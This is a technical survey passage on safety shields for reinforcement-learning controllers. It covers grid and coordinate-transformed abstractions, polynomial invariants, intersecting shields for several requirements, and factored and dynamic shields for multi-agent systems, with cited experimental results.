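A finished shield is often much simpler than the grid used to compute it, since neighboring boxes tend to allow the same actions. Uppaal Coshy merges such neighbors into larger regions and stores them as a decision tree. This reduces the ball's 1.43 million boxes to 2,972 regions and the converter's 136,800 to 571. The allowed actions stay the same, and the shield fits on a small on-board computer. But the full game has to be solved before the shield can be compressed, so compression does not make synthesis feasible for larger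 systems.

### Changing coordinates before cutting the grid

When a uniform grid fine enough to be useful has too many boxes to compute with, a designer can vary the size of the boxes. Several methods in control engineering use layers of grids with different widths, with large boxes where they suffice and small ones elsewhere. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues proposed keeping the grid uniform but changing the coordinates. For the point that circles the obstacle, they replace x and y with the angle and the distance from the center. The edge of the obstacle is then a straight line, and so is the path of every point. The distance never changes along a path, so no box outside the obstacle can reach one that touches it. The algorithm therefore removes no further boxes, even though the grid is as coarse as before.

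In general, the designer chooses a function f that maps each state to its new coordinates and cuts the new space into boxes. To find the successors of a box C, the program goes back to the original system, because that is where the equations of motion apply. It takes f⁻¹(C), the set of all original states that f maps into C, applies the action, and maps the outcomes forward again:

successors of C under a = f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)),

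where δ(X, a) is the set of all outcomes of action a from states in X. The program lists every box that this set touches. When the system runs, the shield computes f(s) for the current state s and looks up the box that contains it.

The proof of soundness is almost the same as for an ordinary grid. If f(s) lies in a winning box C that allows a, then s belongs to f⁻¹(C). For every outcome s′ of a, f(s′) then lies in the set of successors, and therefore in a winning box. So the system never leaves the winning boxes, but these boxes must also contain no unsafe states. Brorholt and colleagues count a box as safe if it lies within f(φ), the image of the set φ of safe states. This suffices if f never maps two states to the same point.

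The shield can be unsafe if f maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same point. Suppose f maps each state of the car-and-wall game to the car's speed alone. A crashed car and a safe car that both have speed 1 then map to the same point, every speed counts as safe, and the shield would let the car accelerate into the wall. A stricter test avoids this by counting a cell C as safe only if all of f⁻¹(C) lies in the safe set φ. The three transformations in the experiments are one-to-one, so they don't have this problem. Brorholt and colleagues recommend one-to-one transformations in any case, because others make the computed successors less precise.

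Their first system is a satellite that circles a center and can also move inward or outward. It must avoid several disc-shaped obstacles and not drift too far out. Angle and distance are again the natural coordinates. The grid in x and y also marked a large area around the central obstacle as lost, although flying ahead is safe there. The new grid followed the obstacle's edge closely.

For the bouncing ball, mechanical energy replaces height as a grid variable. A ball of mass m at height p and velocity v has energy ½mv² + mgp, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This energy stays constant while the ball flies and changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. The grid's other variable has to be velocity. When the grid used energy and height, no box remained safe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

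The cart-pole system has no such conserved quantity, so the designers had to find a transformation by experiment. On a grid of 20 by 20 boxes, the full algorithm removes every box. They stopped it after three rounds, when they could still see roughly from the remaining boxes where the shield would have to switch between pushing left and pushing right. They fitted a cubic polynomial p(θ) midway between the two boundaries, where θ is the pole's angle, and replaced the angular velocity ω with ω − p(θ). The boundaries were flatter in the new coordinates, and a grid of the same size was enough.

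| System | Coordinates | Boxes | Time | Shield exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | x, y | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | yes |
| Satellite | angle, distance | 27,300 | 10 s | yes |
| Ball | height, velocity | 520,000 | 19 min | yes |
| Ball | energy, velocity | 650 | 1.3 s | yes |
| Cart-pole | θ, ω | 400 | not reported | no |
| Cart-pole | θ, ω | 900 | 0.51 s | yes |
| Cart-pole | θ, ω − p(θ) | 400 | 0.24 s | yes |

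The speedup for the ball is probably overstated. The 19 minutes match the 2023 run, which used a grid of 3.6 million boxes rather than 520,000. The same method took only 2 minutes and 14 seconds on a grid of 900,000 boxes. Uppaal Coshy allows a fairer comparison within one tool, where the transformation cut the grid from 1.43 million boxes to 1,300 and the time from 218 seconds to 5, still a large speedup of about 44 times.

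Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields for each system looked similar, and neither shield in a pair allows everything the other does. But trained agents did better with the transformed shields. The satellite earned a reward whenever it reached a target area, and its average score was 1.50 with the transformed shield, 0.79 with the original one and 1.12 with none. All these shields were computed from sampled successors, so the soundness theorem applies to them only if the sampling missed no transition. The theorem also covers only the moments when the satellite picks an action, so a satellite that is clear of an obstacle at two successive moments could in principle clip the obstacle's edge in between.

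### Invariants instead of boxes

A shield needs to know only whether an action keeps the system inside a set from which it can stay safe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a set by a polynomial inequality, without any grid. They start from a trained neural network that controls the system and search for a much simpler program P that behaves similarly, usually a linear formula. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, one such program applies the control action −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. A solver then looks for a polynomial E over the state variables with three properties:

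E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s,
E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s, and
E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever P takes the system from s to s′.

The set of states with E(s) ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant, meaning that a system controlled by P never leaves it once inside. It contains all initial states and no unsafe ones. At each step, the shield predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it executes P's action, which keeps the system inside the invariant. In game terms, the invariant is part of the winning region, and P ensures that at least one action is always allowed.

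If the solver finds no single polynomial that works for all initial states, the algorithm picks one initial state and repeatedly halves the region around it until a program and an invariant exist for that region. It then repeats this from an initial state that no invariant covers yet. For one version of the pendulum, three programs together covered all initial states. The search may never end, and its failure does not prove that the system is unsafe.

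As variables are added, the number of coefficients in E grows much more slowly than the number of boxes. A polynomial of degree D in n variables has at most C(n + D, D) coefficients, a binomial coefficient. At degree 4, that gives 15 coefficients for two variables and 4,845 for sixteen, while a grid over sixteen variables with ten intervals each has 10¹⁶ boxes. Zhu and colleagues computed a shield for a platoon of eight cars with sixteen variables in about 20 minutes, and one for an oscillator with eighteen variables in about 10 minutes.

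The shield is conservative because the invariant leaves out states that some other policy could keep safe but P cannot, and because the invariant's boundary has to follow a polynomial of limited degree. Raising the degree has much the same effect as refining a grid. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours. The shield overrode the network 40,542 times in the test runs with degree 4 and 30,787 times with degree 8. For the platoon, degree 4 took 540 seconds and degree 8 exceeded two hours, as expected for a polynomial with over 700,000 coefficients.

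How much this matters depends on the network. When the pendulum had to stay within 90 degrees, the invariant was much smaller than the permitted region, yet the network never left it and the shield never intervened. With a limit of 30 degrees, the unshielded network reached an unsafe state 41 times in 1,000 runs. The shield prevented all of these and changed only 414 of 5 million decisions. In the oscillator, it intervened 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily.

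The guarantee applies to a simplified model of time, because Zhu and colleagues replace the differential equation with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step of 0.01 seconds. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear systems. The model may include a bounded disturbance, and a designer could in principle make the bound large enough to cover the approximation error, but this would make the invariant smaller. A set-based grid avoids this problem if its reachability tool encloses the true motion.

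Later work tried to make such shields less intrusive. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) dropped the polynomial test at run time. Its shield compares the network's command with that of a verified linear program and replaces it if the two differ by more than a threshold. For a quadcopter, the program is −0.48η − 1.29ω and the threshold is 0.59. An optimizer chooses the threshold to avoid unnecessary interventions. Shi and colleagues report that their shields intervened 1.5 times less often on average than those of Zhu and colleagues, and used 3.9 times less memory. The number of interventions depends on which commands the network gives.

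### Boxes for systems with unknown probabilities

Grids and invariants both require a model of the system's motion, but recent work extends abstraction to systems that designers know only in part. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) computes shields that enforce LTL safety requirements on continuous systems with unknown equations of motion. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers robust MDPs, in which transition probabilities are known only to within a range and an adversary picks the actual values. It computes the shield on a finite abstraction of the original model, which may have infinitely many states. Under the paper's definition, a shield is realizable only if an agent that has complied so far can always continue to comply, whatever the adversary picks.

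Sampling can also support a proof if the designer knows how fast a system's behavior changes from one state to the next. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to estimate how likely the system is to stay within a given set for N steps. They assume that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state, and that these features change no faster than a known rate. The program evaluates only the points of a lattice. Between these points, the estimate can be off by no more than an amount proportional to their spacing, so the program subtracts this amount to avoid overestimating the probability. A finer lattice makes this amount smaller, but, as with any grid, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

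The resulting guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game. From each state in the computed set, the agent can stay in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, and this bound holds only at a chosen confidence level. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that their estimate is conservative for a set fixed in advance. When a program uses the same data to search for the set and to keep updating the shield, they describe the procedure as a practical template that would need a further argument to be certified.

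Some recent shields come with proofs that apply only to a rounded model of the system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) includes a test in which an aircraft has to stay on a taxiway. The model rounds the aircraft's sideways deviation to five values and its heading error to three, and adds one failure state, for a total of 16 states. The paper restricts its guarantees to such finite models and leaves the error introduced by rounding to other methods, so the guarantees do not extend to the aircraft itself until that error is bounded.

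## Combining separate shields for separate requirements

A robot usually has to meet several safety requirements at once, such as keeping clear of walls and never running out of battery. A designer can compute a separate shield for each requirement on the same model, instead of solving one game for all of them, and let the robot take only the actions that every shield allows.

### Intersecting shields and removing deadlocks

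Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the shields for n requirements, where Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions that shield i allows in state s. Their intersection allows

A(s) = A₁(s) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(s).

This set can be empty even if every shield allows something in s. Suppose the car in the car-and-wall game must also never be at distance 1. To keep the two requirements separate, a crash counts as violating only the first. In state (2, 2), the crash shield allows only braking, which takes the car to distance 1. The distance shield forbids braking and allows holding and accelerating, both of which drive the car into the wall. The two shields have no allowed action in common, so (2, 2) is a deadlock.

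To repair the intersection, the algorithm deletes every deadlock and every action that could lead to one. This may leave other states without an action, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. In the example, the intersection starts with 18 allowed state-action pairs. Deleting (2, 2) removes three of them: accelerating at (4, 1), and holding and accelerating at (4, 2). Every remaining state still has an action, so the algorithm stops with 8 states and 15 pairs. A single game that treats both distance 1 and a crash as unsafe gives the same shield.

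### Why the combined shield forbids no safe actions

This agreement holds whenever each Aᵢ is the most permissive shield for its requirement and all of them come from the same game. The repaired intersection C is then the most permissive shield for all the requirements together.

First, C is a shield because every remaining state has an allowed action, and no allowed action can lead to a deleted state. The remaining states also lie in the winning region of every Aᵢ, so they satisfy all the requirements.

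Let B be any shield that enforces all the requirements. B enforces each one separately, so every Aᵢ allows everything B allows, and so does their intersection. The repair removes none of it. Suppose the repair deleted some of the states B uses, and let s be the first. B allows an action in s whose outcomes are all states B uses. The repair had not yet deleted any of these, so s still had that action and was not a deadlock, and the repair would not have deleted it. All of B's states therefore survive. Its actions survive too, because the repair removes only actions that can lead to a deleted state. So C allows everything B allows.

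*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for systems with continuous states, but in general no algorithm can compute the most permissive shields for such systems exactly.

If the component shields are sound but not most permissive, the first half of the proof still holds. The combined shield is therefore safe, but it may forbid safe actions. Suppose the crash shield allows only braking, and a second requirement forbids standing still at distance 4. At (4, 1), braking would stop the car at distance 4, so the shields have no common action and the algorithm deletes the state. With the most permissive crash shield, the car could hold its speed and stop at distance 3. The combined shield can also forbid safe actions when designers compute each component shield on a different grid, because each is then most permissive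 only for its own grid.

The proof also fails for requirements that allow some probability of failure, since these may have no most permissive shield. In the coin-toss model by Heck and colleagues, one shield can allow the fatal action only after heads and another only after tails. Both enforce the same requirement, and neither could allow more without violating it. Their intersection blocks the fatal action after either result, so it is stricter than both shields.

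### A conflict that leaves no states

Suppose instead that the car's speed must never drop to 0. This requirement has a shield on its own, which forbids braking at speed 1 and allows everything else at speeds 1 and 2. The car eventually hits the wall, but this requirement alone does not rule that out. The crash shield also exists on its own. Before any repair, their intersection allows these actions:

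| | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate |
| d = 3 | hold | brake |
| d = 2 | hold | brake |
| d = 1 | none | (lost) |

At (1, 1), the crash shield allows only braking and the speed shield forbids it, so the algorithm deletes this state first. In the second round, it deletes (2, 1) and (2, 2) because the only common action at each leads to (1, 1). In the third round, it deletes (3, 1) and (3, 2) because their only common actions lead to (2, 1). Every action at distance 4 leads to a deleted state, so the fourth round removes the last two states, and the two requirements are therefore unrealizable together.

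Without the repair, the intersection would seem usable, with nine allowed pairs, until the car reached (1, 1). Checking each requirement separately would not reveal the conflict either. If any one requirement is unrealizable, so is the whole set, and nothing needs to be combined. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), which deals with LTL requirements on finite runs, identifies the case where every part is realizable as harder, because the parts must then be combined.

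### Combining shields while the robot runs

A robot in an unfamiliar building detects obstacles only when they come within sensor range, so its safety requirement changes as it moves. Corsi and colleagues assume that designers can list m safe sets in advance and that the requirement at any moment is to stay within some selection of them. There are 2ᵐ possible selections, too many to compute a shield for each. The robot could instead compute a new shield whenever the requirement changes, but it would have to wait for each one.

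Their method computes only m shields in advance, one per safe set. When the requirement changes, the program intersects the shields it needs and removes the deadlocks. To do this, it redirects every action outside the intersection to an extra state, then solves a safety game in which only this state is unsafe. It can ignore the redirected transitions, so each round takes less time than in the original game, and there tend to be fewer rounds. The underlying idea already appears in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), which represents a most permissive shield as a list of forbidden moves. Corsi and colleagues cite it for a similar way of combining strategies in a richer class of games.

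They tested the method on a simulated vehicle with position (x, y) and heading θ. Every 0.1 seconds, its state changes to

x′ = x + 0.1 v cos θ + w₁,
y′ = y + 0.1 v sin θ + w₂,
θ′ = θ + 0.1 a + w₃.

The controller chooses a speed v from 5 values and a turning rate a from 17, which gives 85 actions. The environment chooses the disturbances w₁ and w₂, up to 0.01 in size, and w₃, up to 0.02. The shield receives information only about the obstacles in a square 2 units wide around the robot. It treats a strip 0.3 units wide around this square, called the fence, as unsafe. The controller, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had access to the whole map.

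The program solved the games on a grid, so its shields are most permissive only for that grid. Any cell of the x-y grid could contain an obstacle, so each cell had its own shield. On the coarsest grid, this meant 400 shields instead of 2⁴⁰⁰. A personal computer needed the following times for the advance computation:

| Box width in x, y and θ | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|
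| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues then compared the average computing time per step on 70 random navigation problems. Combining the stored shields was almost always faster than computing a new one, and the advantage grew with finer grids, up to five times faster on the finest. The robot never left the safe states, consistent with the proof, but it sometimes stopped making progress.

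Computing the combined shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds at each step. That is too slow for a vehicle that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, unless it can use its previous shield while the new one is being computed. These games were also small. The box widths imply roughly 14,000 boxes on the coarsest grid and 60,000 on the finest, compared with millions in some of the grids for bouncing balls.

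### What the designer saves

Composition saves work by reusing shields. If the requirements are fixed and each is just a set of safe states, computing separate shields takes more work than solving one game, because it means solving n games over the same states and then doing the repair. Each of the vehicle's 400 shields covers the whole state space, so composition does not help if even one requirement's game is too large to solve.

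Using separate shields offers a further but limited saving when requirements have memory. Separate shields for ten timing rules need only ten small automata. But whether the shields have an action in common depends on the states of all ten automata. If each has four states, the repair may still have to consider 4¹⁰ combinations for every state of the environment. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which the memory of the combined strategy is the product of the memories of its parts.

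Solving the parts first can still reduce the number of combinations, because a state that is lost under one requirement is lost under all of them together. The LTL method for finite runs combines the strategies for the parts rather than their complete automata. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* applies the same principle to limits on speed and acceleration. A speed limit concerns two successive positions, and an acceleration limit concerns three. A track with 100 positions therefore has 10,000 pairs and a million triples. If the speed limit is one position per step in either direction, only about 300 pairs and 900 triples satisfy it, so the acceleration game can leave out the other triples.

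A program can sometimes divide the requirement for the designer. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, show how to split a safety requirement given as a logic circuit into parts and solve the game starting from those parts.

### Shields that keep only their own variables

Each shield has to leave out variables to make its game smaller. In the cart-pole problem, the pole's shield loses nothing by ignoring the cart's position and speed. If the cart must also stay on a short track, a second shield for this requirement could ignore the pole, but the pole's motion affects the cart. To remain sound, the second shield's game must let the environment choose the pole's angle and angular velocity at every step, so the shield may forbid safe actions.

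Removing deadlocks is a bigger problem. If the pole tips to the right, the cart has to move right to catch it, but near the right end of the track it has to move left. Whether the two shields allow a common action therefore depends on all four variables. With 30 intervals per variable, each shield needs only 900 boxes, but removing deadlocks exactly takes a game with 810,000 boxes. If the designer skips this step, the system may reach a state where the pole shield and the track shield allow no common action.

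No repair is necessary if the requirements concern unconnected parts of the system with separate controls. If two water tanks each have their own valve, for example, any allowed setting of one valve is compatible with any allowed setting of the other. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* describes how to look for such cases by analyzing the dependencies between parts of a requirement, so that a program can solve the parts independently.

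### When the current state is already lost

A combined shield guarantees safety only from the states that remain after the repair, and a new requirement may arrive when the system is in some other state. If the shield is most permissive, no other method could guarantee safety from that state either, because the environment can force a violation of at least one requirement whatever the agent does.

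Suppose the car is at (2, 2) under the crash shield when the designer adds the rule against distance 1. The car can either brake into distance 1 or crash. If the crash shield stays in use, it prevents the crash, but the car breaks the new rule. A designer who expected this rule could have used the combined shield from the start, which would have kept the car out of (2, 2). But the combined shield forbids nine pairs that the crash shield allows, even if the rule is never added.

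Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) state this condition explicitly in *Follow the STARs*. Their shields also enforce goals that the agent must eventually reach, and a program can add new requirements while the agent runs. The guarantee carries over only if the agent is in the combined winning region at the time of the update. They note that robots can often retrace their steps, so a new goal stays reachable from every safe state and the winning region does not shrink. None of the requirements added in their experiments shrank the region, so the experiments did not test what happens when the agent is outside it.

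A robot that discovers stationary obstacles can fall back on its previous shield when the new one has no allowed action. The fence alone does not ensure a safe change from one shield to the next. In the first version of their paper, Corsi and colleagues claimed that it did, reasoning that the old shield had already treated everything beyond the visible square as unsafe, so new information could only make more states available. A later version gives a counterexample in which a robot can stay inside its fence only by a maneuver that needs the entire visible square to be free. The robot moves one step to the right, and an obstacle comes into view. The new square no longer has room for the maneuver, so the new shield has no allowed action.

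The old shield still works, because it can keep the robot inside the old square forever, and the robot has already seen every obstacle there. The corrected algorithm switches to the new shield only if the robot's current state is in the new winning region, and otherwise keeps the old one. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action, provided it starts with a shield and the obstacles don't move. If a person walked into the old square, the old shield could allow the robot to collide with them.

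Combining stored shields cannot restore a guarantee that fails because disturbances are larger than modeled. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a different method, which detects at run time when an assumption about the environment is violated, revises the specification with a logic-based learning procedure, and computes a new shield from the revised version. This can handle changes the designer did not list in advance, but it requires the repeated synthesis that stored shields are meant to avoid.

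## Shields that each guard one region

Combining shields by requirement leaves each game as large as before. If the requirement is that robots must not collide, the designer can instead divide the space and use factored shields, each of which guards one region and whichever agents are in it. Two robots at opposite ends of a warehouse cannot collide in the next step, so no shield has to cover both at once.

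### One shield for all agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first brought shields to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2021, starting with a joint shield. The safety game for this shield treats all agents as a single player whose moves are joint actions. In their example, a blue and an orange robot share a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6, and each can move left, move right or stay. The model records only the distance d, blue's cell number minus orange's, which has 11 possible values, compared with 36 pairs of positions.

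The robots collide when d = 0. But if they swap places from neighboring cells, d jumps from −1 to 1 without being 0. The requirement therefore also lists forbidden joint actions. When blue is directly to the left of orange, these are (right, left), (stay, left) and (right, stay), with blue's action first.

When the joint shield replaces an unsafe joint action, it changes the actions of as few agents as possible. If blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to move left from cell 4, the shield executes (stay, stay) and penalizes only orange. This rule can still force a large change on one agent. If the robots try to swap places, stopping both would change two actions, so the shield changes only blue's, sending it left, away from its goal, and letting orange follow.

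ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a joint shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis computed a joint shield for two agents on the same maps, again using only relative positions. The computation took about five minutes on a laptop, and the shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable states.

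### Requests to join and leave

To handle more agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the space into regions by hand and compute a shield for each. In the corridor, one shield could guard cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent in a border cell can ask to leave its region's shield and join the neighboring one. At each step, the program goes through three phases:

1. Factorization: The program looks up which region each agent is in. If an agent's action would take it across a border, the program sends a "leave" request to the old region's shield and a "join" request to the new one's.
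2. Shielding: Each shield checks the combined actions and requests of its agents and replaces unsafe ones.
3. Coordination: An agent crosses the border only if both shields accept. Otherwise it takes a default action, which on a grid is to stay put.

Suppose the blue robot stays in cell 3 while the orange robot tries to move there from cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 accepts orange's request to leave, but the shield for cell 3 rejects its request to join, so orange stays in cell 4. If a green robot had moved into cell 4 in the same step, it would have hit orange. The game for cells 4 to 6 must therefore include the possibility that a leave request fails, and its shield keeps green out of cell 4 until orange has gone.

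This rule forbids some safe moves. A joint shield would let orange and green move left together whenever cell 3 is free, but the factored shields make green wait a step. Where four square regions meet, four robots might each try to move clockwise into the next robot's cell. A joint shield would allow this, but the factored shields block all four moves because each robot might have to stay where it is. If the robots keep trying the same moves, they wait forever. Such situations may not be rare, because eight of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 region are on the border, as are 16 of the 25 cells in a 5 by 5 region.

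A region shield stays small because it handles at most k agents at once. In a joint shield for a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each robot multiplies the number of state-action pairs by 500 (100 cells times five actions). In a shield for a region of 3 by 3 cells, each robot multiplies it by only 70 (ten positions, including "outside", times seven actions, including "join" and "leave"). With k = 2, the region shield has about 4,900 pairs, however many robots are elsewhere in the building.

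### Testing the safety argument

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety by cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe. If an agent crosses and both shields allow the move, the move is safe in both regions. If either shield blocks the move, the agent takes the default action, which the shield for its current region has already accounted for. The designer has to check the conditions that each case relies on.

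This design works only for safety requirements that shields can enforce region by region. Collision avoidance qualifies, because two robots in the same cell are always in the same region. But if robots must keep at least one empty cell between them, neither shield detects a violation by robots in cells 3 and 4, because each robot is alone in its region. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) calls a requirement local if enforcing it within each group of communicating agents enforces it everywhere. With fixed regions, the designer could make neighboring regions overlap so that any two robots close enough to break the rule share at least one region.

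The default action must also be safe. Staying put is safe for a robot that can stop instantly, because the shield keeps other robots out of its cell. It may not be safe for a drone in the wind, or for a robot in the path of a vehicle that no shield controls.

A moving car cannot stay put, so its default action has to be braking. Suppose cars move as in the car-and-wall game but can go faster. Because a shield may block any crossing, each car must always be able to stop within its region. In a region three cells long, this limits every car to speed 2, even if the rest of the track is empty, because a car at speed 3 needs three more cells to stop, and the region has at most two ahead of it.

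The third condition is that no region ever handles more agents than its shield was built for. A shield for two agents does not define what to do with three. The published algorithm passes the actions of all agents in or entering a region to the shield without counting the agents. The designer can add a rule that refuses any join request beyond the limit. Refusing a request is safe if the default action is safe and no region starts over its limit.

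However, this rule can close a region permanently. In the grid experiments, robots stay at their targets once they arrive. If two robots have targets in a region with a limit of two, no other robot can enter once both have arrived, even to pass through. Raising the limit to nine, the number of robots that fit in nine cells, would avoid this but would require a game with 70⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, state-action pairs.

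### Results from 2021

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on four grid maps. On each map, two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. With only two agents, no region could exceed a limit of two, so these tests could not check the third condition. Each factored shield guarded a 3 by 3 block of cells. An agent received 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent.

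The agents learned with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent acts independently except where conflicts occur. The table gives average rewards after 1,000 training episodes, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Joint shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 89.53 (8.66) | 93.85 (7.03) | 93.74 (7.31) |
| Pentagon | 10 | 88.96 (10.96) | 88.44 (12.08) | 84.88 (13.20) |
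| MIT | 18 | 30.38 (42.93) | 73.94 (28.38) | 37.96 (29.96) |
| SUNY | 10 | 84.78 (13.97) | 88.44 (11.97) | 83.77 (14.02) |

Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions, while agents without one collided occasionally on every map. Raising the penalty for collisions was not a reliable alternative. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried this with a simpler learning algorithm, agents still collided, and on two maps they learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

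Agents with factored shields earned almost as much reward as agents with the joint shield on ISR, but only about half as much on MIT. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields delays the agents, but on MIT the agents with factored shields needed only 1.6 more steps than those with the joint shield. An agent that reaches its target in 30 steps should earn about 70 points, so the delay does not explain about 32 of the missing points. Agents lose 10 points each time they hit a wall, which could account for the rest.

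The MIT result may also reflect unfinished training. Even without a shield, the agents needed 43 steps on a map that can be solved in 18. Melcer and colleagues trained agents on the same maps with a different algorithm for 2.5 million steps. Their agents earned 72.0 on MIT with a joint shield and 72.8 without one, and 90.4 on ISR with a joint shield. The study did not test factored shields, so it is unclear how much of the gap on MIT more training would close.

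ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested factored shields with four agents, for which they could not compute a joint shield. The agents moved in an open space, with positions rounded to 0.1 units, and each shield guarded a block of 5 by 5 positions. The agents learned with MADDPG, a deep learning algorithm that trains agents together but lets each act on its own. Without shields, they collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in a task called "cross" and about 14,419 times in one called "antipodal". With factored shields, they did not collide in either task. Rewards were similar with and without shields in "cross" but higher without shields in "antipodal", where the penalty for a collision was only one point.

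### When many agents meet

Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save little unless very few agents ever interact. The grid example supports this, since a region shield for six robots has 70⁶ (about 118 billion) state-action pairs, more than the 62.5 billion in a joint shield for four robots on the full grid. Factored shields are therefore better suited to a large building where robots are spread out than to a loading bay where they all meet.

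Using smaller regions means fewer robots in each but more borders between them. In the extreme case, every cell is a region with room for one robot. These shields are easy to compute, but a robot cannot enter a cell until the previous one has left, so robots can never move forward together in adjacent cells. Larger regions allow more coordination, but their shields must handle more robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues leave the automatic choice of regions to future work.

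### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders cause delays even where robots could easily coordinate. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces them with shields that move with the agents. At first, each agent has its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the program groups agents, for example by position. Agents that come close get a merged shield, which splits when they move apart. The program computes a new shield when a group changes, when an agent is about to leave the states its shield covers, or when the shield expires.

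Four robots standing where four fixed regions meet would now share a shield, which could let them all move clockwise at once. The games also no longer grow with the size of the building. On an open grid, a robot can reach 2k² + 2k + 1 cells within k steps, or 25 cells for k = 3. The method also works in unbounded environments because no shield has to cover the whole space in advance.

To limit the look-ahead, the program adds a clock to the safety game. Each state of the new game consists of a state g of the original game and a time t from 1 to k. The agents win if they stay safe until the clock runs out. The program solves this game while the agents are running.

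On four grid maps with four agents each, neither factored nor dynamic shields allowed any collisions. Agents with dynamic shields earned more reward and reached their targets in fewer steps than agents with factored shields, and by the end of training they needed about as many steps as unshielded agents.

Xiao and colleagues also tested up to 12 agents in a continuous environment where agents have momentum. In this environment, "stay" means that an agent applies no force and keeps moving at its current velocity, so they added a brake action. They compared dynamic shields with control barrier functions, a method from control engineering that keeps a system within a safe set, and with penalties alone. In one task, agents had to spread out to their targets, with these average results over ten test runs:

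| Agents | Reward, dynamic shields | Reward, barrier functions | Reward, penalties only | Collisions, penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

Dynamic shields and barrier functions both prevented all collisions. Their rewards differed by no more than the reported variation between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that dynamic shields are less conservative.

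Xiao and colleagues also removed the brake action and replaced the known equations of motion with a small neural network, trained on 300,000 recorded runs to predict an agent's next position. With four and eight agents, more than 90% of steps were then free of collisions. Because the brake and the exact model were removed together, it is unclear how much of the loss of safety came from prediction errors. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can accumulate and weaken the guarantee. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn shields for cooperating agents without being given a model or a safety requirement. The proofs for factored shields do not apply to these learned shields, because those proofs assume a model that covers all real behavior.

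Dynamic shields take as much computation as a joint shield when all agents gather in one place. With k = 3, 12 robots that can each reach 25 cells have 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, joint positions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but have not analyzed how the computing time grows. Delays also do the most harm in a crowd, because the robots may have to wait for a new shield just when they are about to collide.

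### Why looking k steps ahead is not enough

Xiao and colleagues state that dynamic shields keep agents safe at every step. Their proof covers the steps between one shield computation and the next, but it does not show that the next computation will find a shield. Brorholt and colleagues therefore say that dynamic shields do not guarantee safety at all times.

Suppose two cars drive toward each other on a single track. They are 20 cells apart, both at speed 5, and brake at every step. Each travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops, so they collide on the last step. A shield that looks two steps ahead detects this too late, even if the program computes a new one at every step:

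| Computation | Speed of each car | Distance | Distance after one and two more steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 12, 6 | shield found |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 6, 2 | shield found |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2, 0 | no shield |

Looking further ahead would reveal the collision at the first computation but would not prevent it. If the cars' shields merge only when the cars are 20 cells apart, each shield does not account for the other car until then and lets its own car drive at full speed, so the joint game is already lost when the program first solves it. The grouping distance must therefore be large enough for both cars to stop. Xiao and colleagues leave the grouping rule to the designer.

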